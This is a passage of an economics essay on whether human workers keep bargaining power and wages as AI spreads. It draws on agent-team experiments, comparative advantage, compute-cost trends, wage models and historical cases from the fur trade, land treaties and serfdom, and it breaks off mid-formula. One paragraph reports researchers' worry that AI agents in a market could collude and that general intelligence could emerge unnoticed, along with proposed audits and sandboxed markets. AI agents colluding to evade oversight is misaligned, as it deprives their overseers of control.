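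By the end of the exchange, a commenter accepted that one model might be able to learn any job quickly, but doubted that it could hold the knowledge for every job at once. He guessed that important new contexts would always appear at least as fast as models gained the capacity to hold them. The author saw no reason to expect this of ordinary jobs. Neither had data, and the answer may well differ between bookkeeping and running a research laboratory.

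Another commenter argued that company secrets would keep copies of a model different even if AI systems could merge perfectly. A copy working inside a company can read internal documents that copies elsewhere never see, because the company refuses to share them. Many firms could therefore still have something to trade, as long as they could keep their knowledge to themselves.

### How general current models are

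If the essay is right, a model that is best at one kind of task should usually be best at the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests something close to this with scores from benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers use to compare models. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation. All the benchmarks had positive weights in it, so models that did well on science questions also tended to do well at programming and mathematics.

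A second, much weaker pattern distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, but the pattern was only borderline statistically significant.

Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. The median similarity between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings were nearly as similar for benchmarks from different fields as for benchmarks from the same field. Part of this similarity comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, whether or not the benchmarks test related skills.

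The *ADELE technical blog* objects to the whole approach. It argues that models are excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which should not happen if they had only one to three underlying abilities. It also faults such studies for using too few kinds of benchmark. An average can hide large gaps, and those gaps matter more than the average to a customer who needs one particular task done.

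Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why AI models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep world, since training on ordinary web text let them beat programs built for specific language tasks. Claude's uneven performance across tasks is slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though skills learned from that data could still carry over to other tasks.

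In a deep world, a firm with a better legal model would have little time to profit from it. Specialists have more opportunity in a contingent world, because they can lead wherever the large laboratories have not yet paid to catch up. But a laboratory with enough money could pay for one field after another, and Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many it could cover. Epoch AI also notes that some prominent specialized models already exist, such as OpenAI's Codex series, but OpenAI also makes general models, so Codex does not add an independent supplier.

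These scores provide little evidence about Krier's main reasons for expecting specialization. A benchmark does not include a particular hospital's records, and a table of scores usually leaves out the cost of each answer.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Even if general models beat specialists, splitting a job among several copies of the same model might still work better than giving it to one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 controlled configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks included web research, financial analysis, a planning game and software repair. In some teams the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In others they reported to a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same instructions,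 tools and computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computing power.

On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On web research, agents that talked directly to one another scored 9.2 percent higher. On the planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. A financial analysis breaks into parts that agents can work on at the same time. In the planning game, each step has to satisfy constraints set by earlier ones, so no agent can get far without knowing what the others have done.

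Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination. A single agent has its whole history in one place, whereas a team has to compress that history into messages, which omit information and use up part of the budget. Agents working independently also amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

Extra agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. Better models will pass that threshold on more tasks, which supports the case for one capable model over many agents, though people will probably also give better models harder tasks. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37 percent of the variation in performance. That model was better at choosing among team structures, picking the best one in 87 percent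 of held-out test cases.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens, or small pieces of text that models read and write, used by teams of agents building web applications. Use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. In Becker and Murphy's model, human teams also have a best size. But a smaller team of agents could use fewer tokens in total than a team of eight, even if each agent used more.

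AI agents therefore have some of the same reasons to divide labor as people, and some of the same trouble doing it. But the agents in these experiments all worked for the researchers who had set them up and, unlike Smith's pin-makers, could not hold out for better terms or take their skills to another team.

### Who owns the specialists

A company that owns all its specialized AI systems can divide work among them without sharing power with anyone. If other firms own some of the systems, the company has to share power with them, even if the tasks and technology stay the same. For example, if a drug company designs molecules with its own AI system but relies on another firm's system to write patent applications, the other firm can raise its price, refuse a job or work for a competitor.

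Tomašev and colleagues describe a world in which ownership could be spread out in this way. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do what none of them can do alone. In their example, one agent produces a financial report by getting company filings and market news from a second agent, then having a third extract the figures and a fourth analyze the trends. In a market, agents might also buy the skills they lack from one another. But the example doesn't require a market, since a bank could run all four agents itself and get the same report without paying anyone outside.

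The patchwork exists partly because individual agents have gaps in their abilities, and some of those gaps are closing. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models failed more often than not at software tasks that would take a skilled person three hours. METR has since estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, succeeds at least half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours. Each such improvement lets one agent do steps that used to need several. The argument from cost holds up better, since using a very capable model for simple work may still waste money.

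If AI makes coordination easier, ownership could become either more dispersed or more concentrated. Krier expects AI agents to make it much easier to find trading partners, agree on terms and enforce deals, which would help small independent firms. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that a coordinating agent could also deal directly with every member of a large group, with fewer layers of management. That would help big companies grow. Krier told Justified Posteriors that he does not expect complete decentralization, and gave the example of Walmart, which profits enormously from its size yet still relies on suppliers and local workers. Drexler likewise held that automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralization.

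Separate owners can also depend on the same company. Krier writes that many of the specialized agents may descend from "a few common foundational ancestors". A thousand law, accounting and medical firms might each own an agent but rent the underlying model from the same laboratory. That laboratory could raise its price for all of them or start selling legal services itself. Emerson's analysis suggests that the firms would be much safer if they could switch their agents to another laboratory's model at little cost, which depends on how much laboratories compete.

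The firms' own bargaining power would depend on what they could withhold. A file of good instructions offers little protection because a competitor might copy it or have a model write a better one. Private records, licenses and the trust of long-standing customers are harder to replace. An agent that only performs one step well could have little bargaining power, even in a busy market. For example, if the agent assembling the financial report can choose among fifty suppliers of company filings, each supplier depends on that agent far more than the reverse.

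A market of many owners would bring its own dangers. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents could collude, that nobody might be accountable for what a large network does, and that general intelligence could emerge from it unnoticed. They propose markets cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, with audits and ways to track each agent's reputation. They would also watch for small groups of agents that form lasting, close connections. Someone would have to enforce these rules, and whoever controls access to the market would have considerable power over everyone in it.

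People could work in such a network as well as own parts of it. Tomašev and colleagues consider a network that sets its own objectives and hires human experts only for narrow tasks or physical work. Those experts could sell their work but would have no say in the network's objectives. Their pay would depend on how cheaply AI could do the same work.

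## Human work when computing power is scarce

How cheaply AI can do someone's work depends partly on what else the same computing power could earn. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) used this point in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that most people might have well-paid jobs even if AI one day does every task better than they do, which he accepted may happen.

### Why the better worker may leave the job to someone else

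A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take him away from making deals. Noah Smith borrowed this example from economics textbooks and applied it to AI, which is limited by compute, the computing power used to train and run it. People and AI both need energy, but human brains and muscles use no compute, so a shortage of compute limits AI but not people.

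Noah Smith then imagined an amount of compute that could produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor could produce only $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would produce $1,000 less. The human doctor should see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing so.

Many readers told him he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant. More AI would make the world richer, and a richer world would find more valuable uses for AI, which would raise the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. People in such a world might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment or $300 for a haircut.

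When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most people had taken it as a promise. He had claimed only that good jobs might last, partly because of a limit on AI that does not apply to people. His forecast also depends on AI not outbidding people for the energy and land they need to live.

### A ceiling on pay

Even if compute stays scarce and people keep a comparative advantage, their pay can fall a long way. In this invented example, a computer chip and a person can each spend an hour solving research problems or writing reports.

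| | Research problems solved in an hour | Reports written in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10 | 20 |
| One person | 0.1 | 2 |

The chip could solve half a research problem in the time it takes to write one report. The person takes ten times as long to write a report but could solve only a twentieth of a research problem in that time, and so has the comparative advantage in reports.

Suppose solving a research problem is worth $5. An hour of the chip's time then yields $50 of research, and each report it writes costs $2.50 in lost research. A person who writes two reports in an hour saves the chip's owner $5, so the owner will not pay more than $5 an hour. The person could earn 50 cents an hour by solving research problems alone, so they will not accept less. Both benefit from any wage between 50 cents and $5 an hour.

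Now suppose the owner buys many more chips. The owner uses them on the most valuable problems first, so the value of solving another one drops to 50 cents. A chip-hour is now worth $5, a report costs 25 cents in lost research, and the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour by writing reports. The table has not changed, so comparative advantage has not changed and the person still writes reports, but the maximum pay is a tenth of what it was.

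Noah Smith expects the value of compute to go up instead. If new discoveries doubled the value of a chip-hour to $100, the ceiling on the person's pay would rise to $10. Comparative advantage is consistent with both outcomes. Pay depends on whether people find valuable new uses for compute faster than manufacturers add to the supply.

Better software can lower the ceiling on wages even if compute stays expensive. If the chip could write 100 reports an hour instead of 20, each report would cost 50 cents in lost research at the original price of chip time, and the person could earn at most $1 an hour.

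### The cost of attention

The example assumes that hiring a person takes no effort. The blogger Steve Newman objected to this assumption in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024), a reply to Noah Smith. For many jobs, he wrote, an AI could finish the work in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. The employer would also have to find the right person and agree on a price.

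If an AI system does the explaining and checking, this attention uses compute. In the example, a person's two reports save a tenth of a chip-hour. If instructing the person and checking the reports also takes a tenth of a chip-hour for each hour worked, there is no gain from hiring them. The most an employer would pay per hour is

$$w_{\max} = v\left(\frac{h}{m} - c\right)$$

where *v* is the value of a chip-hour, *h* is the person's output per hour, *m* is the chip's output per hour, and *c* is the compute that instructing and checking the person takes. With *h* at 2, *m* at 20 and *c* at 0.1, the term in brackets is zero, so the maximum wage is zero whether a chip-hour is worth $5 or $5 million. Scarcity makes the compute that the person saves more valuable, but it makes the compute spent on supervision more valuable by the same proportion.

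If supervision took only 0.02 chip-hours, the person could earn up to $4 an hour when a chip-hour is worth $50. That gain would disappear if the chip could write 100 reports an hour but supervised no faster. People have better prospects in jobs where the results are easy to check or little instruction is needed, such as plumbing when the leak is visible.

Newman's other main objection was that workers usually handle something valuable, and an AI may do more with it or damage it less. He doubted that anyone would have a person drive a delivery van once AI systems were much safer drivers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI driver uses $5 of compute an hour and a human driver causes $6 more crash damage an hour than the AI. Even if the person worked for free, the van's owner would be $1 an hour worse off than with the AI.

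One of Newman's readers answered that AI would be so valuable elsewhere that people would accept lower-quality human work to save compute. In the van example, if the AI driver's compute cost $10 an hour, the owner could pay a person up to $4. A high price for compute can therefore make hiring a person worthwhile despite their mistakes, but not if supervising them uses as much compute as they save.

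### What AI work costs now

AI companies usually charge by the token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median listed price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. That is at least a sixtyfold drop, but the models on sale also changed, so the drop does not show how the cost of any particular piece of work changed.

Researchers can get closer to that by measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that this cost had fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year for leading models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer estimate, a fall of 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or a factor of about thirteen a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (2026) takes an example from the same research, in which answering a doctoral-level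 science question to a certain standard cost about 30 cents with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

If the cost of replacing a worker fell by a factor of thirteen each year, a ceiling of $50 an hour would drop below $4 within a year. But the decline tends to slow. According to Pplware, the cost of a given level of performance drops by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. At the slower rate, the $50 ceiling would still be about $11 after a year. One possible reason, mentioned in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

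These estimates track the cheapest model that is good enough at each moment, but few customers switch models that often. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted 21,024 listed prices for the models' capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the data are compatible with anything from 10 to 59 percent. Prices for the same model fell only about 7 percent a year. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen at all.

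Tasks can stay expensive while tokens get cheaper because AI agents use so many of them. Quartz (2026) reports that a Stanford study found agentic coding used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code. If the price per token fell to a sixtieth, agentic coding would still cost about 17 times as much as chat and reasoning did at the old price, although the agent also does much more. An employer deciding whether to replace a programmer needs to know the price of a working program, including the cost of checking it. Prices have fallen fastest for short questions with known answers, so those declines probably exaggerate how fast the ceiling is falling for whole jobs.

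Compute could remain scarce for some time. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models, the most capable available. Working around the clock, these agents would put in as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks, far fewer than the world's workers. But the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so the scarcity depends on how much work needs frontier models.

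Some workers may already be losing bargaining power because AI can replace part of what they do. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The survey does not show how many of those coworkers and contractors lost pay or work.

### What happens as compute keeps growing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would end up if AI could do all work and compute kept growing without limit. He distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work must keep expanding as the economy grows, or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Hospitality, crafts and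 design may be supplementary.

Restrepo shows that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. The number of human workers is limited, so if only they could produce energy, the shortage of energy would eventually hold back everything else. This is consistent with comparative advantage, although that principle could suggest leaving some kinds of bottleneck work entirely to people. In Ricardo's example, if Portugal were a thousand times the size of England, English weavers could not clothe both countries. Portugal would therefore make cloth as well as wine, and the price of English cloth could not rise above what it cost Portugal to make its own.

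A worker's skill is then worth the compute it saves. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

$$Y = p\,(Q + H)$$

Here *Q* is the economy's stock of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate everything that human workers do, and *p* is how much one unit of compute produces. A worker whose job would take three units of compute to replicate earns 3*p*. Restrepo thinks that AI may never take over some supplementary work, but the wage ceiling still applies to it. People doing this work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise it would pay to automate their jobs. The work stays with people because enough of them already do it to keep it cheap.

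The labor share, the part of national income paid for work, is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the economy's compute and *H* is the compute it would take to replicate the whole human workforce. Suppose *H* is 100 units. Workers receive half of all income when *Q* is 100 units, a tenth when it is 900, and 1 percent when it is 9,900. Wages are the same in all three cases, but the income of whoever owns the compute is 99 times as large in the third case as in the first.

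Workers would lose power as compute grew, even though their pay would stay the same. If every worker went on strike when the economy had 100 units of compute, output would fall by half. At 9,900 units, the same strike would cut output by only 1 percent, so workers could no longer threaten to do much damage by refusing to work. Restrepo took his title from this change. He wrote that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in his model nobody would miss them.

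Wages can rise in a second version of the model, in which AI also does scientific research. Technology then makes each unit of compute and each worker more productive. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and technology by 10 percent, wages would grow by about 10 percent a year and output by about 30 percent. This supports Noah Smith's expectation that an hour of work could become more valuable in a richer world. The labor share still goes to zero because output grows faster than wages.

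The compute needed to replace a person is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and a human brain between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. On those figures, all existing computers would equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's estimate of many millions of agents suggests that much useful work takes far less compute than imitating a brain. Restrepo also assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. If software kept improving, that alone would keep lowering the ceiling on wages.

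The transition to this long-run state could be easy or hard. If scarce compute limits automation, workers move gradually from one task to another and total wages rise along the way. If compute is plentiful and software limits automation instead, wages can jump or collapse. Workers may earn a large premium while only they can do some essential task, then lose it when AI learns to do the last such task. Noah Smith, who cites a similar finding by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, also worries about adjustment. If AI took over medicine for ten years and was then moved to more valuable work, few medical schools might be left to train its human replacements.

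### Work that buyers want from people

The economist Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, has suggested that relational work, where buyers care about dealing with a person, is likely to remain scarce. Someone who buys a ticket to hear a human pianist may not want a better performance by a machine.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He argues that few parents would refuse far better medical care for a sick child just because a computer provided it. He thinks enough extra compute could always make up for the missing person, though it might cost more than anyone would want to pay.

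This argument is persuasive where buyers mainly want a result, such as a healthy child, but much less so for the pianist, because the buyer wants a person to have played the music. Compute cannot supply that, so Restrepo's ceiling does not apply. If people always spent 5 percent of their income on such work, the labor share could not fall below 5 percent, and wages would grow along with the economy.

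How much power this would give workers depends on what buyers care about. A singer with devoted fans is hard to replace, but almost anyone can replace a waiter whose customers care only that a human serves them, and billions of people might be looking for work.

### Whether the work pays for the worker

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, yet Europe now has roughly 90 percent fewer of them than in 1890. They took up urban land for stables and a great deal of human time, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. Noah Smith points out that their food had not become too expensive. Many of the remaining horses are kept for pleasure, much like the pianist in the last example.

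Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that Ricardo's theorem assumes that workers will continue to exist. It compares ways of using their labor but doesn't address whether that labor earns enough to feed them. To illustrate, he noted that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that wanted to collect all of it would lose very little by leaving the Earth its share. He argued that this is no reason to expect it to do so, just as Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is no reason to expect him to give someone $77 on request.

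People might offer a superintelligence their work in exchange for sunlight. Yudkowsky compared this to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77, which would work only if Arnault couldn't get one for less elsewhere. People would have to use the sunlight to make something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if they could.

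In a market, then, workers can live on their wages only if their work is worth more than the best other use of the resources that keep them alive. Suppose a person's food, housing and energy cost $30 a day. In the example of the reports, eight hours at $5 an hour brings in $40, which is enough. At 50 cents an hour the person earns $4, which is too little to survive on unless cheap AI has also cut the cost of living below $4. Even a high wage may not cover living costs. If a data center would pay $60 a day for the same land and energy, the person has to match that price, and $40 is no longer enough.

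Matthew Barnett made a fuller version of this argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). The subsistence wage is the lowest pay on which a worker can live. Barnett started from a standard formula for output:

$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b} R^{c}, \quad a+b+c=1$$

Here *A* is technology, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *R* is land and other resources that investment cannot increase. AI that can do any job adds to *L*. If it multiplies labor faster than anyone can build factories and roads, each worker has less to work with, and wages fall.

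AI could also build more factories, which would help, but land would still run short. With *a* at 0.6, *b* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.1 (values chosen only for illustration), multiplying both labor and capital by ten cuts wages by about 21 percent, and technology would have to improve by about 26 percent to offset the loss. Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough for many years, since AI can also speed up invention, but he doubts that it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

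Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation put a floor under wages. When pay fell below subsistence, workers died, and the shortage of labor pushed pay back up. AI systems would remove that floor if they could replace people completely and needed less energy to run than people need to live. Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These personal estimates allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer human workers.

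His argument is consistent with comparative advantage, and he does not claim otherwise. People could still have something to sell but not earn enough from it to live on.

### Limits on AI's use of energy and land

Noah Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit on AI. He cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If compute is hard to build for reasons other than energy, using more energy will not produce much more compute, so people may be able to keep the energy they use.

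Econlib argued in May 2026 that chips are also close to a physical limit. It compared the 48-nanometer spacing of today's transistor gates with the 0.34-nanometer width of a carbon atom and concluded that density could improve only about 140-fold. That calculation is weak because it compares lengths, while the number of transistors on a chip depends on area. The ratio of areas is about 20,000. Better software can also make AI cheaper without smaller transistors.

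In emails published as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024), Newman asked why someone who cared only about material wealth would spend anything on keeping people alive. Such a person could turn farms into solar plants, use building materials for robots and put every surplus into making more chips. Even if compute were scarce this year, the best response would be to build more of it, and supporting people would take resources away from that. Newman did not think the rising cost of chip factories would prevent this. He argued, and Smith agreed, that if nobody could afford the newest kind of factory, companies could build more of the previous kind.

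Noah Smith replied that technology would determine whether investment could overcome the limits on compute. If it could, he said, governments would only need to cap the energy that goes to data centers to protect human jobs. He also suggested nationalizing natural resources and paying the proceeds to the public, as Alaska does through its Permanent Fund. He and Newman ended up agreeing that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited AI enough, and that they would not need work if they received a share of the wealth. Without such limits or a share of the wealth, many people could become destitute, though Noah Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. Newman did not expect a natural limit to appear.

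A cap on data centers would keep compute scarce and leave more energy for people. It would not remove the cost of attention, so it could keep food prices down without making anyone worth hiring. It would also require a government willing to give up some of the output AI could produce. Newman pointed out in his original reply that an argument that relies on such a government is about politics rather than comparative advantage.

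Restrepo offers a different reason to expect workers to keep a decent income. He shows that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so employers would have to pay them at least as much as they could earn there. This applies only to total wages, so particular workers could still lose a great deal.

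The zone would also need land. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument breaks down if production needs scarce resources like this, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He argues that even if it did not, wages and returns on land would together be higher than before, and that people own land just as they own their labor.

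In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. Someone with enough shares or land could live very well without doing work that others needed. But many people own little besides their ability to work. If AI drove up the price of land, landowners would collect higher rents from their tenants.

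## When Europeans traded with Native Americans and when they took their land

Europeans who came to North America for furs usually bought them from Native people, while those who came to farm wanted the land and over time took most of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has remarked that the labor of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. Human workers might face the same comparison if AI systems could use their land and energy. In the fur trade, Native labor was worth more to Europeans than the land for a long time, and the trade's records are good enough to show why.

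### What the trappers supplied

Beaver wool made the best felt for hats, and by the late seventeenth century Europe was running out of beavers. But demand kept growing. England exported about 69,500 beaver hats in 1700 and more than 500,000 in 1760, according to the economic historians Carlos and Lewis. The best pelts came from places with severe winters, such as the land around Hudson Bay in present-day Canada. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm chartered in 1670, built posts on the coast and waited for Native traders to bring furs.

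The largest post, York Factory, drew furs from nearly a million square kilometers. *Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) gives population estimates for the three main Native groups there that total about 8,600 people, though the true number was probably higher. That estimate works out to less than one person per hundred square kilometers. In the 1720s these people brought in about 35,000 beaver pelts a year. Without them, the Company would have had to send its own hunters across the subarctic forest and keep them alive through the winter. The Company shipped no food for trade, and its posts relied partly on fish and fowl that Native hunters caught.

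Native people also improved some of the furs by wearing them. After a year or more of wear, a beaver robe lost its long outer hairs, and the short wool underneath became easier to felt. Between 1713 and 1726, these "coat" pelts sold in London for an average of 6.6 shillings, against 5.5 for fresh ones. Then felt-makers learned to get a similar effect by brushing fresh pelts with mercury salts dissolved in nitric acid, and from 1730 to 1770 fresh pelts sold for more than coat pelts in almost every year. The trappers lost the premium for worn furs but kept the rest of the trade, because the hatters still needed someone to catch the beavers.

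### How the trappers got a better price

The Company kept its accounts in "made beaver", the value of one prime beaver pelt. Its official list priced a gallon of brandy at 4 made beaver and a blanket at 7, but it encouraged its managers to charge more than the list when they could. They also gave presents before trading began. In 1730, Native traders brought York Factory furs with a list value of 47,656 made beaver. They received goods with a list value of 31,834 and presents worth 1,900. Carlos and Lewis turn these figures into a price index:

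$$\frac{31{,}834 + 1{,}900}{47{,}656} \times 100 \approx 70.8$$

The index is useful for comparing years, but a value below 100 does not mean that the Company cheated anyone, since the list was mainly an accounting device. The index stayed near 70 until the French began to compete for furs in the 1730s, and it reached 115 in the early 1750s. If the markup had been the same on every good, a blanket would have traded for about ten pelts in 1730 and about six in the early 1750s.

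Higher London prices alone did little for the trappers. By Carlos and Lewis's figures, a beaver pelt in London averaged about 43 percent more from 1723 to 1737 than in the ten years before, yet the price index at York Factory hardly moved. It jumped in 1738, when the French trader la Vérendrye set up a post in the area that supplied York Factory. Native traders could now play the two sides off against each other, as a child with a second playmate can in Richard Emerson's example. London prices kept rising after 1738, so competition probably doesn't explain the whole increase at York Factory.

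Even without a rival buyer, the trappers could refuse a bad offer. They turned down poor-quality goods, and the head office in London often worried about this in its letters. In 1714 it told York Factory not to sell Brazilian tobacco to employees there unless the tobacco was so damaged that Native customers wouldn't buy it. The Company also had to send gunsmiths to its posts, because guns broke in the cold.

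The trappers could refuse the Company's terms because they did not depend on the fur trade for food. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting for food, gathering and other traditional work took up at least 75 to 80 percent of Native labor. But guns, kettles and blankets changed how people lived, and those who adopted them probably came to need them, so going without trade became harder.

### From trade to treaties

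Higher prices led the trappers to catch more beavers than the population could replace. Native custom let outsiders take beavers for food, so a hunter who spared some could not count on finding them later. The number of beaver pelts traded at York Factory fell from about 34,300 a year in the early 1740s to 15,500 a year in the 1760s. At Fort Albany, another of the Company's posts, it fell from nearly 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749 to 3,600 in 1770.

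Britain took over New France in 1763, but merchants in Montreal carried on the French trade and later formed the North West Company. In 1821 it merged with the Hudson's Bay Company under the Hudson's Bay name, leaving trappers with only one buyer for more than two decades. A trapper in 1830 might do the same work as his grandfather but have far less say over the price. According to eCampusOntario, the company paid trappers in credit, which they had to spend at the post where they sold their furs. It did not pay cash until late in the nineteenth century, when railways were bringing rival traders closer.

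Nobody had needed to remove the trappers from their land before the Canadian colonies joined to form a new country in 1867. Canada took over the Company's territory in 1870 and wanted the southern prairies, part of York Factory's old trading area, for farms and a railway. Between 1871 and 1877 it made seven treaties there and in neighboring regions, under which Native nations were to live on reserves. By about 1880 the bison that fed the Plains nations had almost disappeared, and hunger drove many people onto the reserves, where they depended on government rations. Farther north, where few people wanted to farm, the Company kept buying furs for many decades.

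### When newcomers wanted the land

A fur buyer needs the trapper to come back next year. The Hudson's Bay Company tried to keep the peace among Native groups, and set up separate posts for old enemies, because war interrupted the supply of furs. A farmer who has acquired a field no longer needs its previous owner. The farmer may be better off if a previous owner who still claims the land moves away.

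At first, farmers and governments often paid for land. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney modeled the choice between raiding and trading. As The American Conservative describes the model, disputes were more likely to turn violent when fighting became cheaper, and more likely to end in a bargain when negotiating became cheaper. According to a summary of their evidence quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the U.S. government signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, there were more battles than treaties.

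The summary connects the change to the standing army the United States created for its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. The army let them pass most of the danger and expense to others.

A treaty does not show that the price was fair. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concluded that the United States government used its superior military strength to pay less for Native land. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nation's land is worth 100 to it and a war would cost it 10. If it has an 80 percent chance of keeping the land by fighting, it should refuse any offer below 70. If its chance drops to 20 percent, it should accept anything above 10. Either sale would be voluntary in the sense that the nation preferred it to war. Native sellers also usually had few other buyers, because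 Britain had made the Crown the only lawful buyer of Native land in 1763 and the United States kept a similar rule.

### When the stronger party wants the work but won't pay

Trappers had some protection because buyers needed their work, while people whose land Europeans wanted did not. But a stronger party that needs work done may also force people to do it. The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that forced labor is most tempting when workers are scarce, which is when they should be able to demand the most.

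Suppose a family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on free land. It will not accept less than 100 bushels to work for a landowner, so if it grows no more than that on the landowner's estate, the landowner gets nothing. If the government forbids the family to leave, and the family can survive on 50 bushels, the landowner can take the other 50. Domar noted that Russian serfs survived, and even multiplied, while working for themselves half the time or less.

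Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. The Russian state paid its soldiers with estates. After it began conquering the Volga valley in 1552, many peasants left the central estates for better soil, and landowners competed for those who stayed. The peasants had been free before 1550, but the government gradually took away their right to move, and a hundred years later they were serfs. Domar thought that the American South, with vast fertile land and few people to work it, fitted his theory almost too easily.

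Nor will slavery necessarily end because free workers produce more. Domar compared a free worker, who produces *P*<sub>f</sub> and earns *W*<sub>f</sub>, with a slave, who produces *P*<sub>s</sub> and costs *W*<sub>s</sub> to keep. An owner gains by switching to free labor only if

$$P_f - P_s > W_f - W_s$$

If a free worker produces 100 and earns 80, the employer keeps 20. If a slave produces only 70 but costs 30 to keep, the owner keeps 40. When the population grows enough to push wages down to subsistence, a free worker costs little more than a slave, so owning people becomes pointless. In Domar's words, "they become free provided they stay poor". A large supply of AI workers might likewise leave employers with little reason to coerce people or to pay them.

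The Black Death is the main problem for this theory, as Domar admitted. It killed much of Western Europe's population after 1348 and made workers scarce, but serfdom did not return in England. Domar guessed that the landowners could not unite because those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes the views of other historians, who argued that scarcity had weakened serfdom by letting peasants find vacant land elsewhere.

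Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which either side can be right. An employer chooses an amount of coercion, *g*, such as armed guards or influence over the courts. A worker who refuses the job gets the outside option *ū* minus *g*. The employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability *a*, and *a* rises with the worker's effort. One more unit of coercion lets the employer cut that wage by one unit, which saves *a* on average. The employer therefore adds coercion until

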